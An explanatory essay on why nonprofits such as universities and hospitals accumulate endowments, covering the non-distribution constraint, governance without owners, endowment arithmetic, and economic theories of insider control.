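# Why nonprofits accumulate endowments, and what this suggests about organizations without owners

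## What it means for an organization to have no owner

A nonprofit may take in more money than it spends, but the law forbids it to pay the difference to the people who control it. Universities, hospitals, charitable foundations and churches are commonly nonprofits. They have no shareholders, and some have built up endowments (invested funds that support future spending) far larger than their annual spending. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) puts the number of nonprofits in the United States at about 1.3 million. The easiest way to see how their money builds up, and who could make them spend it, is to compare them with an organization that has owners.

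If a company has $100 million left at the end of the year after paying staff, suppliers and lenders, its directors can pay a dividend, buy back shares or keep the money in the business. If they keep it, the cash adds to the company's value, and any shareholder can get part of that value by selling shares. If the directors then waste the cash, the share price is likely to fall, and an outsider may buy up the shares, replace the directors and distribute what remains. The trustees of a university with the same surplus can cut tuition, hire professors, build a laboratory or add the money to the endowment. They cannot pay it to themselves, and nobody outside the board can require them to cut tuition or build the laboratory. If the trustees cannot agree on a use for the money, the university keeps it.

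### The missing claimant

A shareholder is a residual claimant, a person entitled to what is left after an organization has paid its obligations. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain this role in terms of risk. Most people who deal with an organization are promised a fairly fixed payment, such as a wage, interest or the amount on an invoice. Because the organization's income fluctuates, somebody has to receive the surplus in good years and bear the shortfall in bad ones. They argue that placing most of that risk on one group lowers costs, because everybody else can then spend less effort monitoring and renegotiating their contracts.

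A nonprofit has no owner to collect a surplus in good years or absorb a loss in bad ones. *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) gives the example of a church soup kitchen in upper Manhattan after the stock market fell in 2000–2001, when more people needed meals and donors had less to give. Without shareholders to absorb the loss, a kitchen in that position must either draw on its savings or let people go without meals. The lack of an owner therefore also gives a nonprofit a respectable reason to keep a surplus.

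Whether a nonprofit has an owner depends on how ownership is defined. The blog post *The ownership of firms* (2018) sets out the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's definition, in which a firm's owners hold two formal rights, the right to control it and the right to its profits. A nonprofit's board has control, but nobody has a right to the profits, so by this definition the nonprofit has no owner. A rival school of economists counts control alone as ownership, and Fisman and Hubbard call nonprofit boards owners in roughly that sense. The disagreement is partly about words, but Hansmann's definition is more useful for explaining why nonprofits accumulate money, because a board that has control but no claim to the money does not gain personally by paying it out. An organization without an owner is therefore one in which nobody has both the right to its surplus and the power to demand it.

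### The non-distribution constraint

Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* defined nonprofits by the rule now known as the non-distribution constraint. Under this rule, a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it to those who control it, such as members, officers, directors or trustees. It may still pay salaries, benefits and, as Hwang and Lund note, limited forms of performance pay. Hansmann adds that the organization must retain its net earnings and devote them to producing more of the services it exists to provide. The rule sets no deadline for doing so, so a nonprofit can comply whether it spends a surplus on nurses next spring or holds it in bonds for sixty years.

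Hansmann argued that people give to and buy from nonprofits because the non-distribution constraint protects them when they can't easily judge what they are paying for. For-profit firms serve buyers well when buyers can compare what is on offer, agree on clear terms and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. Hansmann called the breakdown of these conditions "contract failure". A nursing home resident, for example, may be too frail to judge the care, complain or move out, and often an insurer pays the bill. Hospital patients are in a similar position. Donors can find it even harder to check, because what they pay for goes to someone else. In all these cases, a for-profit provider could skimp and its owners would keep the savings. The non-distribution constraint prevents anyone from taking those savings as profit. Hansmann accepted that organizations without a profit motive might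 run less efficiently, but argued that in some industries the protection was worth the loss of efficiency.

Contract failure theory has held up better for nonprofits funded by donors than for those that serve customers. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract failure describes only the donor's problem, and that nonprofits built to serve customers solve a different one. Hwang and Lund observe that parents can now learn a good deal about colleges from published rankings, and that foundations control makers of beer, furniture and car parts, products that buyers can judge well. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, goes further, arguing that the legal form is not a reliable sign of quality because a nonprofit manager who cannot take home the savings from poor service can still benefit from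 working less.

That last objection is also relevant to endowments. If it is right, the constraint prevents self-interested managers from taking cash but still lets them seek comfort, and a large reserve makes their jobs more comfortable. The constraint keeps the surplus in the organization whether or not customers are wise to trust it.

### Who watches in place of shareholders

Every organization whose managers handle other people's money has an agency problem, the risk that the managers serve their own interests instead of those the organization exists to serve. Shareholders have several tools to limit this risk, but Glaeser (2002) stresses in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that few of them have a counterpart in nonprofits.

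| Shareholder's power | What it does about idle cash | Nearest substitute in a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Share in dividends | Moves cash from the company to its owners | None |
| Sell the shares | Lets the owner leave with the money, and lowers the price if many do | Donors can stop giving and customers can go elsewhere, but past money stays behind |
| Sell to a takeover bidder | Lets an outsider buy control and pay the cash out | None |
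| Vote directors out | Puts the board's own seats at risk | Many congregations elect their boards and alumni often elect some university trustees; most other boards choose their own successors |
| Sue on the company's behalf | Enforces the directors' legal duties | A state attorney general can sue |

Shareholders of a large company usually cannot order a dividend, because declaring one is up to the directors. The directors listen when shareholders ask for one because shareholders can use the other powers in the table if they refuse. A donor who asks a university to spend more has only the next gift to bargain with, and a university with a big enough endowment can do without it.

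Fama and Jensen nonetheless thought that donors and boards could do much of what shareholders do. They argue that, in general, where managers do not bear the financial results of their decisions, surviving organizations separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and checking them. In both companies and nonprofits, a board does the approving and checking. A company can safely seat its own executives as directors because the threat of takeover remains as a last resort. A nonprofit faces no such threat, and a board of insiders and their friends could take the donations for themselves. So nonprofit boards generally have few if any insiders with a vote. Their members tend to be substantial donors who serve without pay, and continuing to give money or time is an implicit condition of the seat. Other donors can take those gifts as evidence that the board will pay attention.

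University trustees know little about the details of research or teaching, so they rely on faculty senates, appointments committees and reviews by outside scholars. Presidents and deans usually serve fixed terms, which forces an evaluation at the end of each term. Fama and Jensen could find only one donor-financed organization without a controlling board of donors, the Roman Catholic Church, where parish councils only advise. They suggest that clerical vows and training of little use to other employers partly substitute for such a board by tying priests' interests to the Church's survival.

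The argument is that the arrangement must work tolerably well because it has persisted, and it rests on descriptions of institutions, not measurements of how boards perform. It is also about theft, and a donor on the board has much more reason to stop a president from stealing a gift than to stop the board from saving it. Some donors would rather the gift were saved. Fisman and Hubbard remark that many seem to give for lasting fame, and that a large endowment may attract further gifts because it is a sign that the institution will last.

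The state attorney general is the official monitor outside the boardroom, but Hwang and Lund judge that the office generally lacks the resources and incentive to look closely. When Fisman and Hubbard wanted to compare oversight across states, the most recent survey available to them was from 1974. It showed dramatic differences in legal powers and resources, and an expert told them that the statutes had hardly changed since. The Internal Revenue Service is concerned mainly with whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption, and journalists often find scandals before regulators do.

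Glaeser doubts that governance explains much of nonprofits' good behavior. Their managers have more autonomy than almost any others in the economy, yet they rarely loot endowments, which he credits to competition for customers and donors. But nonprofits seem to face weaker competitive pressure than for-profits. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026), in *Control Without Ownership*, call the governance of nonprofits relatively weak, and Hwang and Lund quote figures from an earlier version of that research showing that about 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals close each year, against roughly 0.2 percent of nonprofit ones. Hwang and Lund read the gap as resilience, but it could also mean that nobody is in a position to shut a failing nonprofit and recover the money.

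### Which organizations lack owners

An organization can have owners without having outside investors. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) describes a surprising number of firms owned by their customers, suppliers or employees, including mutual insurers and professional partnerships. The customers of a mutual savings bank are its residual claimants, and they can withdraw their money on demand. Fama and Jensen describe each withdrawal as a partial takeover or liquidation, because it removes assets from the managers' control without a vote or a bid. By contrast, a university's students and donors have no claim that they can redeem for cash.

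Hansmann's 1980 article distinguished donative nonprofits, which get most of their income from gifts, from commercial ones, which get most of theirs from sales of goods and services. The Salvation Army is largely donative and hospitals are largely commercial, although the Salvation Army also runs thrift stores and hospitals also take gifts. The distinction matters for accumulation because donors could withhold a donative nonprofit's income next year, while patients and their insurers could withhold a hospital's.

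US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A public charity has broad support or serves a function listed in the law, such as running a university, hospital or church, and faces no general minimum on spending. A private foundation usually gets its money from one donor, family or company, and must pay out a minimum each year. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. Its donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. Some foundations, such as the one that controls the brewer Carlsberg, exist largely to own a business. A purpose trust is a legal form set up to pursue a purpose, with no named person as beneficiary. It might one day let an AI system control wealth that no person owns.

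### Restricted endowment and quasi-endowment

The law may treat two dollars in the same university's investment pool differently. One may come from a donor who required the university to keep the principal and use the income for a specific purpose, such as a chair in chemistry. That dollar belongs to the restricted endowment, and the trustees cannot decide on their own to spend it. The other may come from the $100 million surplus. If the trustees vote to invest it for the long term, it becomes quasi-endowment, which they treat as endowment by choice and can legally vote to spend later.

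A university that says it cannot spend its endowment is therefore right about the restricted part, but leaving the rest unspent is a matter of policy. Fisman and Hubbard doubt that even the restricted part constrains trustees very much, since large universities and hospitals can borrow against their endowments, often through tax-exempt bonds, and pay the interest from the income. That probably goes a little too far, because trustees must eventually repay the loan from money they are free to use. More simply, a restricted gift that pays for something the institution would have bought anyway frees an equal sum for other uses. Fisman and Hubbard mention a father who gave his daughter's school a set of storm windows, sure that the school could not turn that gift into anything else.

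### How a fund grows without a decision

One line of arithmetic governs every endowment:

next year's fund = this year's fund + returns + gifts − payout

The fund grows whenever returns and gifts together exceed payout. Gifts here are all additions to the fund, including any surplus that the trustees move into it, and payout is what the organization takes out to spend. If *r*, *g* and *p* are returns, gifts and payout as shares of the fund's value at the start of the year, then the fund's value changes each year by a factor of 1 + *r* + *g* − *p*. It stays level only if *p* equals *r* + *g*.

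Suppose the university puts its $100 million into quasi-endowment, earns 7 percent a year, receives no gifts and pays out 5 percent of each year's opening value. After one year the fund holds $102 million. After thirty years it has paid out about $203 million and still holds about $181 million. If inflation is 2 percent a year, the fund has only kept its purchasing power. If gifts add 1 percent of the fund each year, it reaches about $243 million, a gain of roughly a third after inflation. Even then, the fund may not have grown relative to the university, because costs rise too. To account for this, Fisman and Hubbard divide an organization's net assets by its annual expenses, which gives the number of years it could operate at its present scale on those assets alone.

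Nobody had to propose a bigger endowment during those thirty years. The trustees voted on a payout each year as part of the budget, and the size of the fund followed from it. To keep the fund level, somebody would have had to notice that returns and gifts exceeded the payout and then persuade the board to spend more. Shareholders in a company with $181 million of idle cash have a reason to do that. At the university, the job falls to whoever chooses to take it on, and restricted gifts add principal that the trustees could not freely spend even if they agreed. The fund can also shrink without anyone proposing it, when markets fall far enough to make returns negative.

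## Why nonprofits hold endowments and how large they need to be

Trustees who spend less each year than their fund brings in can usually give a reason. Most scholars who have examined these reasons write about universities, which publish better endowment figures than other nonprofits, but much of the reasoning also applies to museums, hospitals and schools. A reason may justify having an endowment without justifying a large one. Endowment sizes are easiest to compare as multiples of the annual budget. *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (Hansmann 1990) reported an average endowment of two annual budgets for 206 of the better-endowed private colleges in the United States. *Why University Endowments are Large and Risky* (Gilbert 2015) put the average for US research and baccalaureate universities at more than three.

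### Equal treatment of generations

The economist James Tobin set out the best-known defense of endowments in a 1974 article, *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*. Tobin described trustees as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". In his account, they assume that their institution will last forever, and they give a student a century from now the same weight as a student today. They therefore spend only as much as will let the fund support the same activities indefinitely, and they expand those activities only after new gifts arrive. Hansmann notes that Tobin was describing how trustees think and did not clearly endorse it.

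Tobin's rule sets the payout but not the size of the fund. A fund worth half the annual budget and one worth ten times the budget both follow the rule if they pay out their real return, meaning the return after inflation. Any new gifts then make the fund grow. Yale, for example, estimated its long-run real return at 4.5 percent. Hansmann subtracted each year's additions to Yale's endowment from its withdrawals and found that the net withdrawal was below 4.5 percent in every year but one from 1920 to 1985.

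Hansmann's main objection is that later generations will probably be richer. US output per person grew by 1.7 percent a year after inflation from 1929 to 1985. At that pace, students fifty years from now will be about 2.3 times as rich as today's, so a university that saves for them transfers money from a poorer group to a richer one. Fairness would seem to require the university to borrow now and have later students repay the debt through higher tuition. Hansmann accepts that competition limits such borrowing, because heavily indebted universities could lose students to newer ones without debts.

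Saving might do more good in total, even if it is unfair. Hansmann compares a real return of about 4 percent with income growth of about 2 percent. Over fifty years, a dollar in the fund grows to about $7.10, while incomes grow 2.7-fold. If doubling people's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, spending the $7.10 then does about 2.6 times as much good as spending the dollar today. But the value of an extra dollar may fall faster than that. If doubling income cuts it to a quarter, the gain from waiting disappears.

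Some defenders of endowments argue that education keeps getting more expensive, so a fund must grow to cover the same share of its cost. Hansmann replies that if education will cost more later, it makes little sense to buy less now to buy more later. Universities also invest in the future when they train scholars or build laboratories. Adding to the endowment helps later students only if stocks and bonds earn a better return than those investments. These objections are fairly damaging to Tobin's rule, though Hansmann's formal model leaves out the benefits of research to people who never attend the university.

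The way universities invest is also hard to reconcile with fairness between generations. Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) find in *Why are University Endowments Large and Risky?* that a university committed to such fairness would spend little and hold fairly safe assets. Universities instead keep more than 75 percent of their endowments in risky assets. The higher expected return lets today's students receive more, while later students bear the risk.

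### A reserve against bad years

Hansmann takes the need for a financial buffer more seriously. Companies have bad years too, but a university has fewer ways to get through them. It cannot sell shares, and its specialized buildings make poor collateral. It cannot easily lay off tenured professors, and it has to teach the students it has admitted until they finish.

The size of the buffer depends on how much income the university might lose and for how long. If income falls short by a share *s* of the budget for *n* years, then, ignoring investment returns:

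fund needed = *s* × *n* budgets

A university that loses a quarter of its income for four years needs a reserve equal to one year's budget to cover the loss. Hansmann considered a much worse case, in which Yale permanently lost all its federal money, about a quarter of its budget. Yale's endowment was then worth 4.4 times its annual budget and already supplied about 8 percent of that budget, so Yale would have to draw a third of a budget from it each year. At that rate, the endowment would last thirteen years if it earned nothing. Hansmann estimated that with returns on the unspent money it would last twenty years, or about eight if Yale used only unrestricted funds.

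Few emergencies would require that much, and Hansmann doubts that universities built their endowments mainly as buffers. A university that spends a fixed percentage of its fund each year has to cut its budget when markets fall, whereas a buffer would be drawn down to maintain spending. Irregular gifts do not explain permanent funds either, because they give a university reason to spread a large bequest over several years but not to keep it forever.

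In *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds*, Merton (1993) treats the endowment as one of a university's assets, along with future gifts, grants and business income. The university estimates what each income stream would be worth if investors could trade it, and adds these values to the endowment. It chooses the best mix of investments for the total, then subtracts what the income streams already provide.

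In Merton's example, a university has a $400 million endowment and expects other income worth $200 million. That income behaves like $100 million in stocks and $100 million in cash. The university wants 60 percent of the $600 million total, or $360 million, in stocks. Its other income already provides the equivalent of $100 million, so the endowment should hold $260 million in stocks and $140 million in cash. If the other income behaved entirely like stocks, the endowment should hold only $160 million in stocks. A university whose alumni give more when the market rises therefore already has a "shadow" investment in stocks and should hold fewer of them in its endowment.

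Merton also suggests using the endowment to offset rising costs. A university that owns local housing, for example, gains when house prices rise, which is also when it must pay more to attract professors. The method takes the size of the endowment as given, so it can help trustees decide what to hold and how much to spend, but not how large the endowment should be.

Merton credits the economist Fischer Black with taking a similar approach in a 1976 article, *The Investment Policy Spectrum*. Black also criticized the common argument that endowments can take large risks because they have a long time to recover. According to *Optimal Endowment Investing* (Muermann and Smetters, 2019), he objected to considering the fund apart from the people with a stake in it. The paper adds that a government can tax later generations to share a loss, but a university cannot commit future alumni to give during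 a recession.

### Financing research and talent

Hoxby (2014), in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, proposes a purpose for endowments that Hansmann did not consider. In this model, a university tries to add as much as it can to society's knowledge and skills by financing students and research that would otherwise go unfunded. Banks are badly placed to do this because they cannot easily judge which students or projects are promising, cannot buy a share of a person's future earnings, and cannot collect from everyone who benefits from a discovery.

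Hoxby compares the university to a venture capitalist, an investor who puts money and expertise into risky projects in return for a share of the proceeds. The university subsidizes its students' education but cannot legally demand a share of their later earnings, so it encourages them to feel an obligation to the next generation. Successful alumni then repay the university with gifts, which finance new students and research.

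An endowment encourages giving by assuring donors that the university will keep doing valuable work. Most of the value of an endowed gift lies in the future, and a university that lets its teaching decay until it closes will lose that value. Accepting endowed gifts therefore gives its leaders a reason to maintain standards. But as the endowed share of gifts rises, total giving increases while each dollar becomes less useful, because endowed money is less flexible. The university should choose the share that makes the total value of its gifts greatest.

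This reasoning applies much better to restricted endowment than to quasi-endowment, which commits trustees to very little. According to Hansmann, quasi-endowment made up 34 percent of the average university's endowment in 1985.

Hoxby's model sets no target size for an endowment, because the endowment has no purpose apart from the projects it finances. Spending should rise when good projects are plentiful, which rules out formulas such as 4.5 percent of the fund's average value. Hoxby considers it a warning sign if a university's financial portfolio keeps growing faster than its investments in people and research. Such growth would make sense only if future projects were much better than today's and the university could expand quickly enough to take them on. To apply this test, a university would have to put a value on its students and research, which Hoxby acknowledges universities do not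 try to do.

Gilbert and Hrdlicka also model how a university chooses between investing in its own projects and in financial markets. If its leaders care only about research and teaching, they invest in their own projects whenever these offer a better return than the market, and they keep the endowment mainly as a buffer. A university with few good projects holds a large but safe fund. The model produces funds that are both large and risky only with a further assumption, such as insiders who put their own benefits ahead of growth or a legal cap on payouts.

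The model caps spending at 7 percent of the endowment a year, so a university would need a $1 billion fund to spend $70 million from it in one year. Gilbert and Hrdlicka attribute this cap to the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a template for state laws on investing and spending endowments. But UPMIFA only offers states an optional presumption that spending above 7 percent is imprudent, so it probably explains less than the model implies.

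Gilbert and Hrdlicka conclude that a permanently large, risky endowment is a sign that a nonprofit has poor projects or leaders with other priorities, though an outsider cannot tell which from the fund alone. Muermann and Smetters offer a more favorable explanation for the risk. In their account, donors tend to hold back because they benefit from one another's gifts, but a riskier endowment leads cautious donors to give more in case it does badly.

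### Independence from funders

An endowment can also protect a university from the people who pay for it. Hansmann reports that Harvard received 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature between 1700 and 1800 and came under pressure over religious policy. Public funding for Harvard and Yale ended in the early nineteenth century. Both universities then raised endowments from private donors, and by the 1840s the endowments supplied more than 40 percent of their income. This freed them from the legislatures but gave donors more influence, and Boston's business elite came to dominate Harvard's administration.

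Replacing a funder permanently takes much more money than surviving a few bad years. A fund worth *F* budgets with a payout rate *p* provides *pF* budgets a year. To cover a share *f* of the budget forever, *pF* must equal *f*, so:

fund needed = *f* / *p* budgets

To cover 40 percent of its annual budget at a 5 percent payout rate, a university needs an endowment eight times that budget. The rate must also be low enough for the endowment to keep up with the university's costs. If that means paying out only 4 percent, the endowment must be ten times the budget.

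Hansmann doubts that the desire for independence explains modern endowments. If universities had worried about relying on Washington, they would have built up their funds as federal support grew. Instead, Yale's endowment fell from about fourteen times its annual budget in 1945 to three times in 1975, although weak stock markets caused part of the later decline. As for whether independence is desirable, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008), considers stable research institutions that answer to neither markets nor elections "a very great social good". Hansmann recalls Adam Smith's warning that endowments can also shelter irrelevance and sloth.

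The Trump administration's cuts to university funding have made the question more urgent. In *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (2025), the law professor Allison Tait argues that the justification for large endowments may change with the times, and that they should now serve as buffers against government pressure. She wants the richest universities to spend more from their funds, but warns that this may not be enough to save the research university in its present form. Donors can apply pressure too, and Tait recounts how Marc Rowan successfully campaigned for the removal of the University of Pennsylvania's president after a congressional hearing in 2023. An endowment protects a university less from donors when it is counting on their next gift.

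### How far apart the answers are

The table applies both formulas to the same loss of income, again ignoring returns on the buffer.

| Share of budget to replace | For two years | For five years | Forever, at a 5 percent payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.2 budgets | 0.5 budgets | 2 budgets |
| 25 percent | 0.5 budgets | 1.25 budgets | 5 budgets |
| 40 percent | 0.8 budgets | 2 budgets | 8 budgets |

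At a 5 percent payout rate, replacing lost income permanently requires an endowment ten times as large as covering the loss for two years, and four times as large as covering it for five. The two formulas give the same endowment size only if the shortfall lasts twenty years. An endowment of three times the annual budget is therefore generous protection against a recession but far too small to replace 40 percent of a university's income permanently, so trustees who do not specify its purpose can defend almost any size.

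Restrictions complicate the comparison. Tait, in *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments* (2026), reports that only about 20 to 25 percent of endowment income at Harvard, Yale and Stanford is unrestricted. Even when the income is unrestricted, the university may have to preserve the principal. So the buffer formula is best compared with quasi-endowment and other spendable reserves, though restricted funds can count toward permanent support when they free up other money.

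An endowment can provide both a buffer and permanent income, but drawing on it as a buffer reduces the permanent income. Suppose a university's endowment equals eight years of spending and pays out 5 percent a year, which covers 40 percent of the annual budget. The university then loses other income worth a quarter of its budget each year for four years. Covering the loss uses up one year's budget from the endowment. At the same payout rate, the remaining seven years' worth covers only 35 percent of the annual budget, so the university must permanently cut its spending or find the other 5 percent elsewhere.

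Trustees who want to preserve the fund forever have a reason not to use it in an emergency. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) found that universities cut payouts below their own stated policies after financial losses. The same reluctance would weaken an endowment as political protection, since a government that expects trustees to cut programs before drawing down the fund can still do a lot of damage by withholding money.

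## Who controls a nonprofit

Trustees have the legal power to decide whether a university spends its endowment or cuts programs, but they depend on its managers for most of what they know about the university. According to several theories, control of a nonprofit passes to its staff because there is no owner to intervene. The theories differ on whether staff would rather spend money or save it.

### Boards that choose their own successors

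Most charitable nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, meaning that the sitting directors elect new ones. Glaeser argues that the chief executive generally has a large say in the choice. A board that first represented the main donors may therefore come to share the executive's views. Many US foundations set up by conservative donors have staff who lean left, and Glaeser observes that these foundations tend to move left over time. Some donors reportedly limited the life of their foundations because they feared this.

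Directors can easily see what a new building costs or what the president earns. They find it much harder to judge a lecture or an operation, so Glaeser expects them to control construction and salaries fairly well but the quality of the work poorly.

Lewellen and colleagues compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with those of 14 publicly traded for-profit systems between 2009 and 2018. The nonprofit boards averaged 19.8 directors, and the for-profit boards 9.0. An average of 1.19 directors on the nonprofit boards were non-executive employees, mostly physicians, while the for-profit boards had none. Among directors with no ties to the system, 39 percent at nonprofits and 61 percent at for-profits had worked in health care. The median independent director of a for-profit system earned about $270,000 a year and held about $594,000 of its stock, while nonprofits typically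 paid independent directors nothing.

A nonprofit may want a large board to raise money and represent the community. But a large group of unpaid directors, many of them new to health care, probably has to rely more on what executives and doctors tell them.

### How senior staff gain influence

Glaeser's model treats the chief executive and the board as a single manager who chooses how much to produce, *N*, and what kind of product to offer, *X*. At a university, *N* might be the number of students and *X* the emphasis on research over teaching. Donors want *X* to be zero, senior staff want it as high as possible, and the manager's own preference, *M*, lies between zero and one. The manager tries to maximize:

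*f*(*N*) − *g*|*X* − *M*| − *C*(1 − *X*)

The first term is the manager's satisfaction from running a larger organization, which rises more slowly as the organization grows. The second is the manager's dislike of departing from *M*, and *g* measures how strong that dislike is. The third is the trouble that unhappy staff can cause, for instance by obstructing the manager's plans or complaining to newspapers.

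The organization must also break even. In the simplest version, each student costs *K* to teach and pays a lower price, *P*. Endowment income, *E*, and gifts cover the difference, along with basic wages, *W*. Gifts are worth *D* when donors get what they want, and fall by *d* for each unit of *X*. Staff accept slightly lower pay for work they prefer, which saves *s* per unit. The number of students is then:

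*N* = [*E* + *D* − *W* − (*d* − *s*)*X*] / (*K* − *P*)

If the lost gifts exceed the savings on pay, moving toward the staff's wishes means teaching fewer students. Suppose each student costs $10,000 more than tuition brings in, and a certain shift toward research loses $1 million a year more in gifts than it saves on pay. The university must then teach 100 fewer students. A university with $5 million a year for subsidies would shrink from 500 students to 400. One with a large endowment and $50 million a year would shrink only from 5,000 to 4,900, so its manager has much less reason to resist the staff.

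Customers can restrain staff too, because a university that ignores what students want must charge less or lose them. This restraint also weakens as the university gets richer. A loss of income makes the manager more attentive to donors and customers.

Glaeser finds this pattern in the history of universities. Around 1900, Jane Stanford, the sole trustee of Stanford University, was able to have an economist dismissed because she disliked his left-wing views. By 1970, after decades of growth in university income, tenure was fairly universal at four-year colleges. Professors at rich universities also taught less and did more research. Glaeser argues against the explanation that students had come to want professors who did research, because teaching colleges such as Amherst still compete well for students. Amherst is an awkward example, since its endowment is very large for its number of students.

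Hospitals offer better evidence because the trend reversed. In 1825 the trustees of Massachusetts General Hospital put a retired sea captain in charge. Doctors gained control as medical advances brought in more paying patients, then lost some of it after 1980, when government programs and insurers began to pay less generously. Art museums, which hold most of their wealth as art and need donors' help to buy more, have remained closer to their donors.

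These histories fit the model, but Glaeser selected them to illustrate it. Medicine and scholarship became more specialized over the same period, which would have made them harder for trustees to supervise even without more money. The model also assumes that a nonprofit spends everything it receives, so it can explain who benefits from a large endowment but not why the endowment grew.

### Hospitals run for physicians

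The economists Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch proposed in 1973 that a nonprofit hospital works like a cooperative owned by its doctors. Malani, Philipson and David (2003), in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, suggest that the doctors are free to run the hospital to maximize their joint income because it has no investors to challenge them. An investor in a for-profit hospital has a claim on its profits, and so has good reason to learn enough about medicine to question the doctors' decisions.

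In the main version of the model, the doctors share the income equally and decide whom to admit to the staff. They add a colleague only if the newcomer would bring in at least as much as the current average. Suppose ten doctors share $4 million a year after other costs, or $400,000 each. An eleventh would bring in $300,000 and would accept a salary of $250,000. A for-profit hospital would hire that doctor, but the cooperative would not, because an equal split would cut everyone's income to about $391,000.

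Pauly and Redisch used this reasoning to explain why many hospitals were small and why neighboring ones duplicated facilities. If a hospital turned doctors away, they could open another. The non-distribution constraint does not stop doctors from taking the surplus, because they can bill patients separately while the hospital only breaks even. The surplus then never appears in the hospital's accounts.

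The model also implies, oddly, that a hospital may shrink its staff and treat fewer patients when the price of care rises, because the average income per doctor may rise by more than an additional doctor would bring in. Malani and colleagues find little evidence of this behavior.

### Managers who want size and quality

In *Toward a Theory of Non-Profit Institutions*, a draft of an article published in 1970, Newhouse (1969) argues that trustees cannot judge a nonprofit's manager by profit, so the manager's pay and promotion depend on something else, probably the institution's prestige. Prestige comes from size and especially from quality. In a hospital, doctors also press for quality and size, because they want good equipment and enough beds for their patients.

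The manager therefore tries to provide as much care as possible, at as high a quality as possible, without running a larger deficit than the hospital can cover. Up to a point, better quality also attracts more patients. Beyond that point, it raises costs so much that the hospital must treat fewer people, and the manager has to choose between quality and quantity. The manager could spend any surplus on more care or better care, and so has no reason to keep it.

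Such a manager would still try to avoid waste, because savings could pay for more care. But the hospital may refuse to offer cheaper care that patients want, because that care would lower its average quality. It may also buy equipment it barely uses. Newhouse cites a federal commission's finding that 30 percent of the 777 US hospitals equipped for open-heart surgery had performed none in the year it studied. Of the 548 that had, 87 percent averaged less than one operation a week. These figures fit the theory, although insurers that paid whatever a hospital spent could have encouraged the same purchases.

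### Universities that spend all they raise

The economist Howard Bowen, a former president of Grinnell College and the University of Iowa, made a similar argument about universities in *The Costs of Higher Education* (1980). He held that universities raise all the money they can and spend all they raise in pursuit of excellence, prestige and influence. His argument is known as the revenue theory of costs, because it implies that a university's income determines what it spends on education. A university can always build a better laboratory or hire a more distinguished professor, so new income raises costs.

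Bowen made an exception for the few universities that become very affluent, which he wrote can save a great deal and build up endowments (Thelin and Trollinger 2010, *Forever is a Long Time*). His theory therefore describes most universities' annual budgets better than it describes the richest ones' savings. A university can spend its whole operating budget while its endowment keeps growing.

### Officials who protect the organization

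The sociologist Robert Michels thought insiders would take control even where members could vote them out. In *Political Parties* (1911), he examined socialist parties and trade unions, especially the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to democracy. As these organizations grew, they needed full-time officials, who learned to negotiate, manage money and run the party's newspapers, while most members rarely came to meetings. Members could still vote against their leaders, but few others had the experience to replace them. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

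Michels also argued that officials who depend on an organization for their living become cautious and treat its survival as an end in itself. Such officials have an obvious reason to build reserves, though Michels was not writing about endowments. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, described one exception to the "law", an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and often replaced each other. A nonprofit with a self-perpetuating board does not hold the elections that made this turnover possible.

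### What insiders would do with a windfall

The theories differ most clearly about what would happen if a nonprofit unexpectedly received money with no conditions attached.

| Theory | Who has the most influence | Likely use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Glaeser | Senior staff, once the organization is rich | Activities that senior staff prefer |
| Pauly and Redisch | Physicians | Higher incomes for physicians |
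| Newhouse | Managers seeking prestige | More services and better equipment |
| Bowen | University leaders seeking excellence | Higher spending, except at very rich universities |
| Michels | Full-time officials | Protecting the organization, probably through saving |

A researcher could test these predictions by comparing nonprofits that received such a windfall with similar ones that did not. If the recipients spent it all, their accounts would show whether the money went to patients, equipment or staff. If they still held more financial assets than the other nonprofits many years later, that would favor the theories that predict saving. The comparison would have to cover several years, because even a manager who intended to spend everything might do so gradually.

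High costs alone cannot show which theory of nonprofits is right. Malani and colleagues show that three theories all predict higher average costs at nonprofits than at for-profits: that managers are altruistic, that doctors run the hospital as a cooperative, and that nonprofits provide quality customers cannot check (contract failure theory). The theories differ in their predictions about hospitals' size and response to prices, but they found few studies that tested those predictions. If forced to choose, Malani and colleagues would favor altruism, though the altruistic models they review also assume that nonprofits end each year with no surplus.

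The economist Mark Duggan studied a government program in California that gave extra money to hospitals that treated many poor patients. According to *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), private nonprofit hospitals added the money to their financial assets and did not improve care for the poor. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) cite this as evidence that nonprofits can hold on to profits for a long time, and note that universities have done so for centuries.

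Duggan's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that managers or doctors quickly spend whatever comes in. But for-profit hospitals also saved the money, so the lack of an owner cannot be the whole explanation. A for-profit hospital's shareholders, however, could later receive the savings. Public hospitals kept none of the money, because local governments cut their subsidies by a dollar for every dollar the hospitals received. In effect, the local governments took the surplus for other uses, as an owner might have.

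### Evidence of insider control

Executive pay provides some of the clearest evidence because researchers can compare it across organizations. In *Board composition and nonprofit conduct*, Brickley, Van Horn and Wedig (2010) examined 308 nonprofit hospitals between 1998 and 2002. They estimated what each chief executive would earn in the wider market and counted anything above that as excess pay. Hospitals whose boards included the chief executive and other employees paid more than the estimate, by a fairly small but statistically significant amount. The excess was larger where the hospital faced no competition.

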